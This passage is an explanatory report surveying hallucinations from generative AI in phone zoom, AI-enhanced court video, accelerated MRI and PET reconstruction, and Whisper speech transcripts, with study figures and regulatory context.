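Ryou and colleagues retrained a newer model, VOSR, using a fast approximation of their own hallucination score. On RealSR, its hallucination score fell from 1.02 to 0.95, while PSNR and the quality rating both rose slightly. VOSR therefore had room to improve before reaching the tradeoff curve. But the lower hallucination score is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained the model on a close approximation of that score.

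All of these scores require the original photograph. Developers can use them to help choose a model, but a newsroom can't use them to check whether an enhanced frame is accurate.

### A phone zoom that leaves people alone

Google limits which subjects its generative zoom processes. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the zoom runs a diffusion model on the phone. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommends it for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, and Android Authority reports that Google confirmed the model does not process people. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced that the zoom's range would increase from 100x to 120x, with a footnote that results may vary.

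PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the newer phone still sharpened animals and objects but not people. Android Authority complains that on the Pixel 10, unsharpened people stand out from the smooth background like stickers. This looks odd, but it avoids adding wrong details to people, where they could do the most harm.

The exclusion does not cover text. PetaPixel found that when text was too small to read, the phone replaced it with nonsense shapes. A clear but wrong number plate, like the one where enhancement turned an R into an A, is worse than nonsense because somebody might copy it down.

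At zoom levels up to 30x, Pixel phones can obtain extra detail more safely than by generating it. Google explains that the camera takes a burst of photographs while the user's hand moves slightly. Each frame samples the scene at different points, so together the frames contain more information than any one of them. This information reduces the number of possible scenes that match the photographs, whereas a generative model picks one from those that remain.

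Generative zoom is defensible when nothing depends on the details. Many arrangements of a distant deer's fur fit the same blurred photograph, and any of them will do for a souvenir. A posterior mean would be more accurate pixel by pixel but would make a worse souvenir. PetaPixel's reviewer generally dislikes generative AI in photographs but found the results usable, especially for social media.

*Hallucination Score*, a 2025 paper written mostly by Samsung researchers, said that users could not trust the generative models of the time for phone zoom. The researchers judged that damaged text or an altered face would put users off more than blur.

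A sensible test is whether anyone would act differently if another possible original were the true one. Nobody would if the deer's fur were different, but the police might arrest someone else if a face in crime footage were different. The answer can also change after the photographer has saved the picture, for example if a car in a zoomed view of a street, kept as a souvenir, turns out to have left the scene of an accident.

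### Enhanced video in court

The leading US ruling on AI-enhanced video came in *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State murder case. As Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains, the jury was already going to see a bystander's ten-second phone video of the shooting. The defence also wanted to show a version it had enhanced with AI, but on 29 March 2024 the court refused to admit it.

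Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* explains why a Washington court excluded a video enhanced with Topaz Video AI. Courts in Washington admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The court decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and found that they had not peer-reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence's own expert, a videographer, did not know what videos the software had learned from. The court also held that the risk of confusing the jury outweighed any value the enhanced video had. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's worry about a "trial within a trial" over how the model worked.

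The prosecution's expert testified that the software multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, so it had generated most of what the jury would see. This objection is weak on its own, because plain enlargement to the same size also calculates about 15 of every 16 pixels. More importantly, plain enlargement uses a published formula and only the pixels in the frame, while an AI enhancer also uses patterns from other videos. The expert's more serious complaint was that the software had removed information that was in the original.

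Reproducible results would not have guaranteed accuracy either, as Bahat and Michaeli's number plate shows.

Resch also cites Cohen and colleagues' theorem as proof that the more realistic a model's images become, the more uncertain they must be. This overstates the theorem, which limits only the best possible system.

The trial used the original video, and the jury convicted Joshua Puloka in May 2024. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that allowed video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence. *Puloka* is one trial court's ruling on one product, so another court could decide differently if someone tested a tool properly on comparable footage. New York's highest court took up a dispute over video evidence in February 2026, but it concerned how to authenticate clips, not enhancement (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*,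 2026).

Resch advises defence lawyers to demand the original file, the software version and every setting. They should also ask whether the operator made several attempts and, if so, why the operator chose this one. An operator who can generate eight versions of a blurred face can pick the one that looks most like the defendant.

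## Medical scans reconstructed from partial measurements

A hospital can usually obtain a complete scan if the patient lies still long enough. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow because the scanner collects its measurements line by line. It measures *spatial frequencies*, the strengths of the broad and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that hardware limits how fast the lines can be collected, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip some. A scan accelerated fourfold collects about a quarter of the lines.

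Filling the gaps in the measurements with zeros produces blur and overlapping ghost images. Scanners reduce both by using several receiver coils, each of which picks up the tissue nearest to it most strongly. A learned model adds a prior. Its developers delete some of the lines from complete scans and train a network to recover the complete image. Many leading designs alternate between cleaning up the image with a network and adjusting the result to better match the frequencies the scanner measured.

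### Two pixels and one sum

An image of two pixels with brightness a and b has two spatial-frequency components, the sum a + b and the difference a − b. In this example, healthy tissue looks like (5, 5) and a small lesion changes it to (8, 2). A complete scan of the lesion measures a sum of 10 and a difference of 6, and only (8, 2) fits both. A scan at twice the speed measures only the sum, which fits (8, 2), (5, 5), (2, 8) and every other pair of the form (5 + t, 5 − t).

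In general, a scanner turns an image x into measurements y = Ax plus noise, where A is the *measurement operator*. In the example, A simply adds the two pixels. The *null space* of A contains every change to the image that leaves Ax the same, which here means all multiples of (1, −1). Any image splits in exactly one way into a measured part and a null-space part:

x = x_meas + x_null, with A · x_null = 0

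For the lesion, the measured part is (5, 5) and the null-space part is (3, −3). Without noise, the data determine the measured part completely and leave the null-space part unconstrained. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this split to distinguish errors caused by the prior from other errors.

If the patient has a lesion and the software outputs (5, 5), the pixels still add up to 10, so the output matches the data perfectly but omits the lesion. If the patient is healthy and the software outputs (8, 2), the output matches just as well but shows a false lesion. The number plates with 0, 1 and 8 passed the same kind of check. Requiring the output to match the data is still worthwhile because it rules out answers such as (9, 9). However, *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) points out that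 a network that is not allowed to change the measured part cannot remove noise from it.

Bayes' rule shows why rare findings are at most risk. Both candidates would have produced the same measurement, so p(y | x) cancels out and

p(lesion | y) / p(healthy | y) = p(lesion) / p(healthy)

The scan does not change the odds of a lesion. If one such spot in 100 is a lesion, the posterior mean is (5.03, 4.97), which a radiologist could not tell from healthy tissue. Posterior sampling would show a lesion in 1% of patients, whether or not they had one. A rare lesion that lies entirely in the null space will therefore almost always be missing from the reconstruction, even if the prior is perfectly accurate.

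Most real lesions affect many frequencies, and the scanner measures some of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a test of the extreme case, in which the scanner measures little of a detail. The researchers took details from one brain scan, removed most of what the scanner could have measured, and added the remainder to a scan of another brain. A U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, returned almost the same picture with and without the added detail. However, one mass looked quite different after the removal, and the researchers could not say whether the combined image was realistic. The test shows that a network can lose such a detail, but it does not measure how many real lesions resemble it.

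Detail outside the null space can also be lost in practice. Suppose a second coil measures a + 0.99b. For the lesion it should read 9.98, which together with the sum of 10 gives b = 2. If noise lowers the reading to 9.96, the same calculation gives b = 4. Bhadra and colleagues therefore group such noise-sensitive components with the null space.

### Tumours that followed the training set

MRI can produce several kinds of brain image, including FLAIR and T1-weighted. Software that translated one kind into the other could make a second scan unnecessary. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed how training such software to produce realistic images can change the diagnosis.

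The researchers used 1,700 slices from a collection of synthetic brain scans, half of them with tumours. One of their methods, CycleGAN, learns from two collections of unpaired images. Its training uses a critic network to make the translations resemble the target collection, and another network to turn each translation back into its source. The researchers kept the share of tumours among the FLAIR images at 50% and varied the share among the T1 targets from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They then translated 300 new slices and used a classifier to check each result for a tumour.

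The classifier detected more tumours in the translated images when the target collection contained more of them. A model trained only on healthy targets removed tumours from the images of patients who had them, while one trained only on tumour targets added them to images of healthy brains. The classifier was only about 80% accurate, but the same changes are visible in the printed examples.

The guessing game explains this result. If half the inputs contain tumours and none of the targets do, a faithful translator produces tumours half the time. A judge who calls every image with a tumour artificial and every other image genuine will be right 75% of the time. The translator can fool this judge completely only by erasing every tumour. More generally, if a share s of the inputs and a share t of the targets contain tumours, a perfectly realistic translator must falsely add or remove tumours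 in at least a share |s − t| of the images. Requiring the network to turn each translation back into its source does not prevent this, because the network can hide the necessary information in the translated image.

Cohen, Luck and Honari also trained a model on matched pairs of images to minimise pixel error alone. It showed the least bias, and failed clearly only when its training set contained no tumours. Leaving a disease out of the training data can therefore cause errors even when a model is not trained to produce realistic images. The comparison with CycleGAN does not fully isolate the effect of training for realism, because CycleGAN was trained on unmatched images. A GAN trained on matched pairs gave steadier diagnoses than CycleGAN, although its pixel error still varied with the share of tumours in the training set.

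This is the clearest case so far of realism itself causing the error, but Blau and Michaeli's theorem does not explain it. They define realism by comparing outputs with the true distribution of originals, whereas CycleGAN's critic used a collection with the wrong share of tumours. Realism and faithfulness would therefore have conflicted even if every FLAIR image had determined its T1 image exactly. Correcting the share removes this source of conflict but does not guarantee a faithful translation, because a model could erase ten tumours, add ten to other patients' scans, and still match the target share.

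Cohen, Luck and Honari advised doctors not to diagnose from translated images. Eight years later, in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) gave similar advice about translating between scans that show anatomy and scans that show function. In one of their examples, a realistic image of the brain's glucose use, generated from an MRI scan, shows falsely high uptake in a region where the error could lead to a wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Function can change before anatomy does, so the MRI scan may not contain the information needed to infer glucose use.

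### False vessels in the fastMRI challenge

The fastMRI project, run by researchers at Facebook and New York University, held a reconstruction contest in 2020. Teams trained models on thousands of complete brain scans and then reconstructed 894 others from which the organisers had removed most of the measured lines. Six radiologists compared the three best entries in each of three tracks with the complete scans, using six cases per track.

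At fourfold acceleration, the finalists' images mostly showed the disease well, and the radiologists sometimes struggled to tell the entries apart. At eightfold acceleration, fine detail disappeared, and several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable. They had the same complaint about a track that tested the models on scanners from other manufacturers.

Some images contained false anatomy. One entry added a blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a prominent vessel. In other cases, a model turned an abnormality into a normal structure. Muckley and colleagues do not say how often these errors occurred, and they knew of no automatic way to measure them at the time.

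The finalists trained their models to match the complete scans, using a similarity score called SSIM, in some cases combined with pixel error. None of them trained with a critic network. A reconstruction can therefore invent anatomy even when training does not explicitly reward realism. In at least one example, Muckley and colleagues suspected that an early stage of the network had created an artefact and that later stages had reshaped it to resemble normal anatomy. More data or a better network could correct such an error, whereas the theorem concerns errors that no system can avoid.

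The images with false structures had high SSIM scores. Yet in 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best ranking to the finalist with the highest SSIM. The score was useful for comparing whole systems but could not be used to detect a false vessel in a particular scan.

In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) estimate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a pea, changes the PSNR of a brain scan by only about 0.03 decibels under their assumptions. This corresponds to a 0.7% change in mean squared error. They also reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that reported both an image-similarity score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. The true number may be higher, because they classified the studies mostly from their titles and abstracts.

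### Counting the patches that went wrong

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, look for local errors instead of averaging over the whole image. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the paper does not represent its policy. Their method works as follows:

1. It cuts the reconstruction and the complete scan into matching patches.
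2. It compares each pair at successively finer levels of detail.
3. It flags the patch if the two stop agreeing at too coarse a level. Known errors, found by experts or calculated from the null space, determine where that limit lies.

They tested it on MRI and on computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays.

| Task | Method | PSNR (dB) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, enlarged fourfold | Plain enlargement | 32.9 | 39.0% |
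| CT, enlarged fourfold | SRGAN | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| CT, enlarged fourfold | SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, complete data | Standard conversion | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Standard conversion | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Hand-designed prior | 28.1 | 21.4% |
| MRI, a third of the data | U-Net | 28.2 | 21.9% |

The method flags lost detail as well as invented detail, which is why plain enlargement does so badly. The learned systems removed many errors but left far more than a complete scan has. In MRI, the U-Net did no better than a hand-designed prior. SR-WGAN had a much higher PSNR than SRGAN but slightly more flagged patches, although Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

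These percentages don't measure how often errors occur in hospitals. All the CT images came from one patient, and five of them helped set the limit for flagging a patch. The MRI figures come from four scans of children, reconstructed by a U-Net trained on adults. The CT images in the table were also sharper than those used for training. On smoother images like the training data, the two GANs' rates fell to 3.7% and 4.2%.

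Some of the errors could matter to a patient. In one CT image, SRGAN produced two loops of bowel where there was only one. In another, it made fat look like air, and radiologists search for even small pockets of air where there should be none.

### What radiologists miss on faster scans

A misplaced texture may not change the diagnosis, so the more important test is whether doctors still find the disease. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer in scans of 120 patients, 25 of whom had it. The researchers simulated faster scans by discarding data from complete ones. At sixfold acceleration, a scan that took three to nine minutes would take at most a minute and a half.

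Accuracy here is the probability that a radiologist gives a patient with cancer a higher suspicion score than a patient without it. It fell from 0.86 on the complete scans to 0.82 at threefold acceleration and 0.80 at sixfold. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the change at sixfold ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12.

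The radiologists rated the images made at threefold acceleration as sharper and less noisy than the complete scans, even though accuracy was slightly lower. Some of the loss was recovered when they also saw images of water movement in the tissue, which van Lohuizen and colleagues had not accelerated. Accuracy was then 0.88 with the complete scans and 0.85 at sixfold acceleration. The radiologists caught 97% of cancers at every speed.

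A study of positron emission tomography (PET) found a similar gap between how scans look and what they show. PET detects radiation from a tracer inside the body, so a shorter scan or a lower dose gives a noisier image. In *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising*, readers rated denoised scans taken at 20 seconds per section of the body slightly higher than the standard 70-second scans. But on the denoised scans they found only 70% of the lesions they had marked on the standard ones, and 27% of the lesions they marked had no match. Ordinary inconsistency between readings explains much of this, but not all. When the readers read the standard scans a second time, they found 80% of the original lesions, and 10% of their marks had no match.

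Other studies had more encouraging results on scan time and image quality. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated the quality of 113 pairs of fast and conventional images from 26 patients, without knowing which was which. The fast scans took about half as long and maintained image quality. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* reports scans after brain tumour surgery that were 30% to 42% shorter and that doctors strongly preferred. On one type of scanner, the new images occasionally changed a doctor's view of whether any tumour remained, and a preference for the new images does not show which view was correct.

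Shorter scans reduce discomfort, give the patient less time to move and blur the image, and let a hospital examine more people. Lower doses expose the patient to less radiation. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reconstruction can keep faint lesions visible when the dose is reduced moderately. With larger reductions, small faint lesions may fade even though noise measurements still look good.

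### Why rare findings are hard to test

If a study of 26 patients finds no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 patients with no serious errors. To establish the same limit for a rare disease, all of those patients would need to have the disease.

Mai and colleagues found that none of the datasets named in their review covered acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Granstedt and colleagues note that even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities, so the same missing cases can weaken both the prior and the test of it. They also cite a 2024 case report in which the reconstruction of a fast MRI scan showed a false separation of cartilage in a patient's joint.

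Granstedt and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to mislead the person using the device. They argue that a system with fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse care if doctors can no longer recognise the errors that remain. A radiologist who sees streaks across an image has reason to request another scan, but would have no such reason if the reconstruction added an extra loop of bowel.

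Fast scans can still be a reasonable choice despite this risk. If a prostate examination also includes unaccelerated images, those may show a detail that the fast scan lost. Using a single highly accelerated scan to rule out a small, faint and unusual lesion is much harder to justify on the present evidence.

### What US regulators ask for

According to *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology*, all the major MRI manufacturers now sell learned reconstruction for routine use. Published evidence has lagged behind. In *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025) identified 14 products on the market and searched for studies up to June 2024. They found none for four products and selected 21 articles on the other ten. Only four of those articles tested diagnosis on newly recruited patients, each with 100 patients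 or fewer, and none of the 21 analysed hallucinations.

In the United States, the FDA has cleared several reconstruction and image-cleaning products for clinical use. Xia and colleagues describe the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. In the draft, the FDA recommends rigorous performance tests, including measures of diagnostic accuracy, and asks manufacturers to manage a product from development through hospital use. It also warns that wrong outputs can make a device unreliable, but does not mention hallucination by name.

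After a product goes on sale, the FDA relies on reports of harm, general safety rules and follow-up studies it can require from manufacturers. It does not require radiology departments to monitor the software's performance continuously. Reports of harm are a weak safeguard against lesions erased by the software, because a doctor has no reason to report a scan that looks normal. The American College of Radiology has started a monitoring programme, Assess-AI, partly in the hope of influencing future law. Xia and colleagues propose measuring hallucinations directly and using the results to set a minimum radiation dose, below which hospitals should not rely on AI to clean up the image.

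## Speech transcripts with sentences nobody said

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022, is usually accurate, but it sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody spoke. Like the document readers that repair misspellings, it uses a language model to write its output. Recordings contain pauses, music and background noise, for which the correct transcript is blank.

### How the text continues when the speech stops

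Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers. Its decoder then writes the transcript in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the decoder gives every possible token a probability based on the audio x and the tokens already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

When speech is clear, the audio determines most of the decoder's token choices, but when the recording contains only the hum of a fan, the earlier tokens determine them. In an invented example, once the decoder has written "thanks for", the next word might be "watching" with probability 0.8 whether or not anyone said it. The text ends only when the decoder outputs a special end marker.

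Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody curated this material by hand, so silence, noise or music may be paired with arbitrary text. A model trained on such pairs learns to write text where there is no speech.

Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. The standard software discards the segment if this probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Aparin and colleagues explain that invented text often passes this filter because the decoder gives it a high probability.

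*Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) ties the text more closely to the sound. For each short stretch of audio, a CTC network outputs a piece of text or a blank, and silence should produce blanks. The software then merges repeats and removes the blanks. Each output can depend on the surrounding sound, but not on the text the network has already produced.

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with a CTC recogniser on 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. Much of Whisper's text was harmless. It transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so", and only 8.5% of its invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

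In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a CTC recogniser and a *transducer*, which also processes audio step by step but takes its earlier text into account. They used 10,058 recordings of real speech, most of them degraded by echo, gaps or other distortion. An automatic check flagged 185 CTC transcripts and 116 transducer transcripts as very different from the correct text. A language model judged that one of the flagged CTC transcripts and eight of the flagged transducer transcripts contained fluent, unrelated content. A sample of the unflagged transcripts suggests about 28 more cases for the transducer, which would bring its total to roughly 0.4% of its transcripts, but this estimate is very uncertain.

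Sayed and colleagues also bypassed the last stage of each network's encoder. The CTC recogniser then mostly produced garbled fragments that faintly resembled the speech, and the transducer repeated words. Such output is useless, but readers can tell that something has gone wrong, as they can with a blocky JPEG.

### 13,140 recordings, transcribed twice

The best-known study of text that Whisper invents is *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). They used 13,140 recordings, averaging about 10 seconds, from interviews with 437 people in the United States. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

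The researchers sent every recording to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented passages tended to change between transcripts, while correctly transcribed words usually stayed the same. The researchers therefore looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more tokens than the human transcript, and checked these by hand. In one recording, the speaker only mentioned picking up bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash.

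The check confirmed invented passages in 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues give the rate as 1.4% of transcriptions, which is the share of recordings affected in at least one run. Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented passages.

Of those 312 transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%; invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%; and false authority, such as thanks to viewers or a website address, in 8%. The transcript of one speaker's account of a boy taking an umbrella included an invented passage in which the boy killed several people.

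Whisper invented passages for 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to this gap, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the controls. In their statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Aphasia itself raises the odds by about 44% when pauses and the number of words are equal, though the evidence for this is weaker. Pauses therefore seem to explain only part of the gap. Among speakers with aphasia, the share of audio without speech was 42.4% in recordings with inventions and 40.6% in the rest, so pauses are also a poor guide to which recordings will fail.

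Comparing two runs undercounts invented text, because a false sentence that appears identically in both never reaches the human check. With all randomness switched off, Whisper would produce the same text every time, so this method would find nothing. The comparison also misses a wrong phrase that is no longer than the one it replaces. Koenecke and colleagues also excluded suspicious text in other languages, because checking it would have taken more resources.

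In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 recordings again and found inventions in only 12. Some improvement was likely due to chance, since they had selected these recordings for their errors. But about two thirds of the recordings had produced inventions in both earlier runs, so chance cannot explain such a large drop. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update to Whisper in late November. They also found one new invention in a sample of 250 other recordings.

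None of the services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced comparable invented text on the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But this was a weak test of the other services, because Whisper had failed on these recordings and the test would have missed any service that invents text only on different ones.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators check transcripts from seven recognisers for words with no basis in the audio. The recordings were company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. All seven recognisers invented text, including three from Nvidia that are not versions of Whisper. One of these, Parakeet, is a transducer, which works through the audio step by step, so that design does not prevent the error. Parakeet's inventions were mostly stock fillers,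 and ten phrases accounted for 83% of them.

### Why the reported rates range from 0.01% to 100%

If a recording contains no speech, any words in its transcript are wrong, so errors can be identified without judging what the words mean. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, and it produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs. Others included credits for subtitle writers, which suggests that video captions in the training data were a source.

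Length mattered more than the type of sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of an empty room's background noise. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips, but the rate is 100% if a lone full stop counts as a hallucination.

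Three papers tested the same Whisper model on the same city sounds but counted hallucinations differently. Wang and colleagues counted any output and got 99.97%. Aparin and colleagues counted clips that passed Whisper's two-part filter and got 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded clips whose no-speech probability exceeded 0.6 and got 76.08%.

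The choice of recordings makes an even larger difference. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and counted transcripts that had long repetitions or that included words where a speech detector found no speech.

| Collection | Type of recording | Clips with inventions |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings with distant microphones | 2.94% |
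| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech (clean) | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but GigaSpeech excludes the stretches without speech, where most of these errors occur. A test on carefully cut speech will therefore understate the problem.

*HALAS* took its earnings calls from the same Earnings-22 collection, but its annotators found invented words in 23.8% of large-v3's transcripts. They checked only the 3,611 clips on which the seven recognisers disagreed most. The 858 affected transcripts make up 1.5% of the whole collection, and the true share could be higher because nobody checked the other clips. Even 1.5% is about four times Zolkepli's figure, because the annotators also counted words invented in the middle of speech.

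### What word error rate misses

Researchers usually judge transcripts by *word error rate*,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Every word counts equally. If a patient says "I have no pain in my chest" and the transcript drops "no", the word error rate is one in seven, the same as for dropping "my".

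Rare inventions also have little effect on the average word error rate. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 12 words each, and ten of the transcripts gain an invented eight-word sentence. This adds 80 errors to 12,000 words and raises the rate by only 0.67 percentage points. Koenecke and colleagues point out that the type of error matters as well as the number. A reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence gives no such clue and can change the reader's opinion of the speaker.

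In *HALAS*, some transcripts contained invented text at a word error rate of just 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Long repetitions, by contrast, can raise the rate sharply. For one version of Whisper tuned for Malay, Zolkepli found that dropping the roughly 1% of transcripts with long repetitions cut the word error rate from 60.7% to 33.9%. The rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because calculating it means dividing by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

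### Fewer inventions, but more missed speech

Researchers have tried several ways to stop Whisper from inventing text when it transcribes noise. Wang and colleagues traced over 75% of the invented text for city sounds to three of the 20 *attention heads* in each decoder layer, components that control how much influence earlier tokens have. They retrained only these heads on noise paired with empty transcripts. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder's output as it ran, without changing the model's weights. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed a pattern associated with invented text from the decoder's internal values, either for every recording or only for those Whisper had already rated as probably containing no speech.

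All three groups tested large-v3 on the city sounds and on clear readings from audiobooks.

| Method | City sounds with text | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, only when in doubt | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, always | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

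The groups used different counting rules and set-ups, so their starting figures differ and the rows do not give a fair ranking. Some fixes also lost or garbled real speech. The "only when in doubt" version discarded 2.86% of the clear speech recordings. Aparin and colleagues' adjustment raised the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings from 9.29% to 59.92%, partly because they had built it with a tool not trained on Chinese speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on noise, inventions almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 100%.

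An older remedy, using a separate speech detector to remove the silent parts before Whisper receives the recording, compared well. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, a system with such a detector invented text for 5.24% of non-speech clips on average, against 4.09% for their "only when in doubt" method. The detector system had a word error rate of only 2.67% on clear speech and rejected none of the speech. But detectors also make mistakes, and they cannot stop Whisper from inventing text while someone is talking.

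Zolkepli explains that training on silence alone can backfire because it can make a model less likely to write anything, whether or not there is speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained on many recordings without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips, compared with 59.5% for the model it came from. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone really spoke, down from 68.0%.

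To reduce these inventions, Zolkepli added training recordings in which a synthetic voice actually says "thank you for watching" and other phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced inventions on real audio without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model still wrote words for 47.8% of the audio without voices, down from 99.9%, while its recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. Whisper could therefore improve at both tasks at once, so a tradeoff between them is not inevitable.

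### Recognisers built on large language models

Many newer recognisers pass the encoder's output to a general-purpose language model, which can use its wider knowledge to resolve unclear words. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, measured how often seven such systems invented text. The rates were between 0.007% and 0.014% on English recordings, and up to 1.778% on speech that mixed Chinese and English.

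These rates look far better than Whisper's in 2023, but they are based on a much narrower definition. Xie and colleagues counted a transcript only if it was more than 50% longer than the correct one and shared no words with it. The peanut butter transcripts would not count, because they began with part of what the speaker said. The figures show that complete fabrication is rare on standard tests, but they don't measure how often a recogniser adds a false sentence to a correct one.

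Language models also introduce new kinds of error. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe recognisers that translate a phrase when the speaker switches language, or carry out a spoken request to "please translate" instead of transcribing it. Others repeat text or omit most of the speech.

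Kuang and colleagues tried to correct this by choosing whichever of the model's likely tokens best fits the sound. They tested the method on recordings selected because four recognisers had failed on them. Of 3,997 detected failures, 28.8% became faithful transcripts and 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors. Counting those ordinary errors as "removed" failures makes the repair look better than it is, although they may be less misleading than an unrequested translation.

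### Clinics, courts and job interviews

Koenecke and colleagues note that organisations already use speech recognition for tasks ranging from medical care to the surveillance of prisoners. They warn that an invented sentence could become part of a trial record, or that a patient's notes could list drugs nobody prescribed. If a company scores job applicants from transcripts of video interviews, more frequent errors for people with speech impairments could also breach US disability law. The researchers identify these as risks and did not document actual cases.

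A low error rate per recording can still affect many conversations. At the 2023 rate of 1.2% per transcript, a 30-minute appointment split into 180 ten-second pieces would have an 89% chance of containing at least one invented passage, if the errors were independent. The December 2023 version would do better, but the sample of 250 is too small to show by how much.

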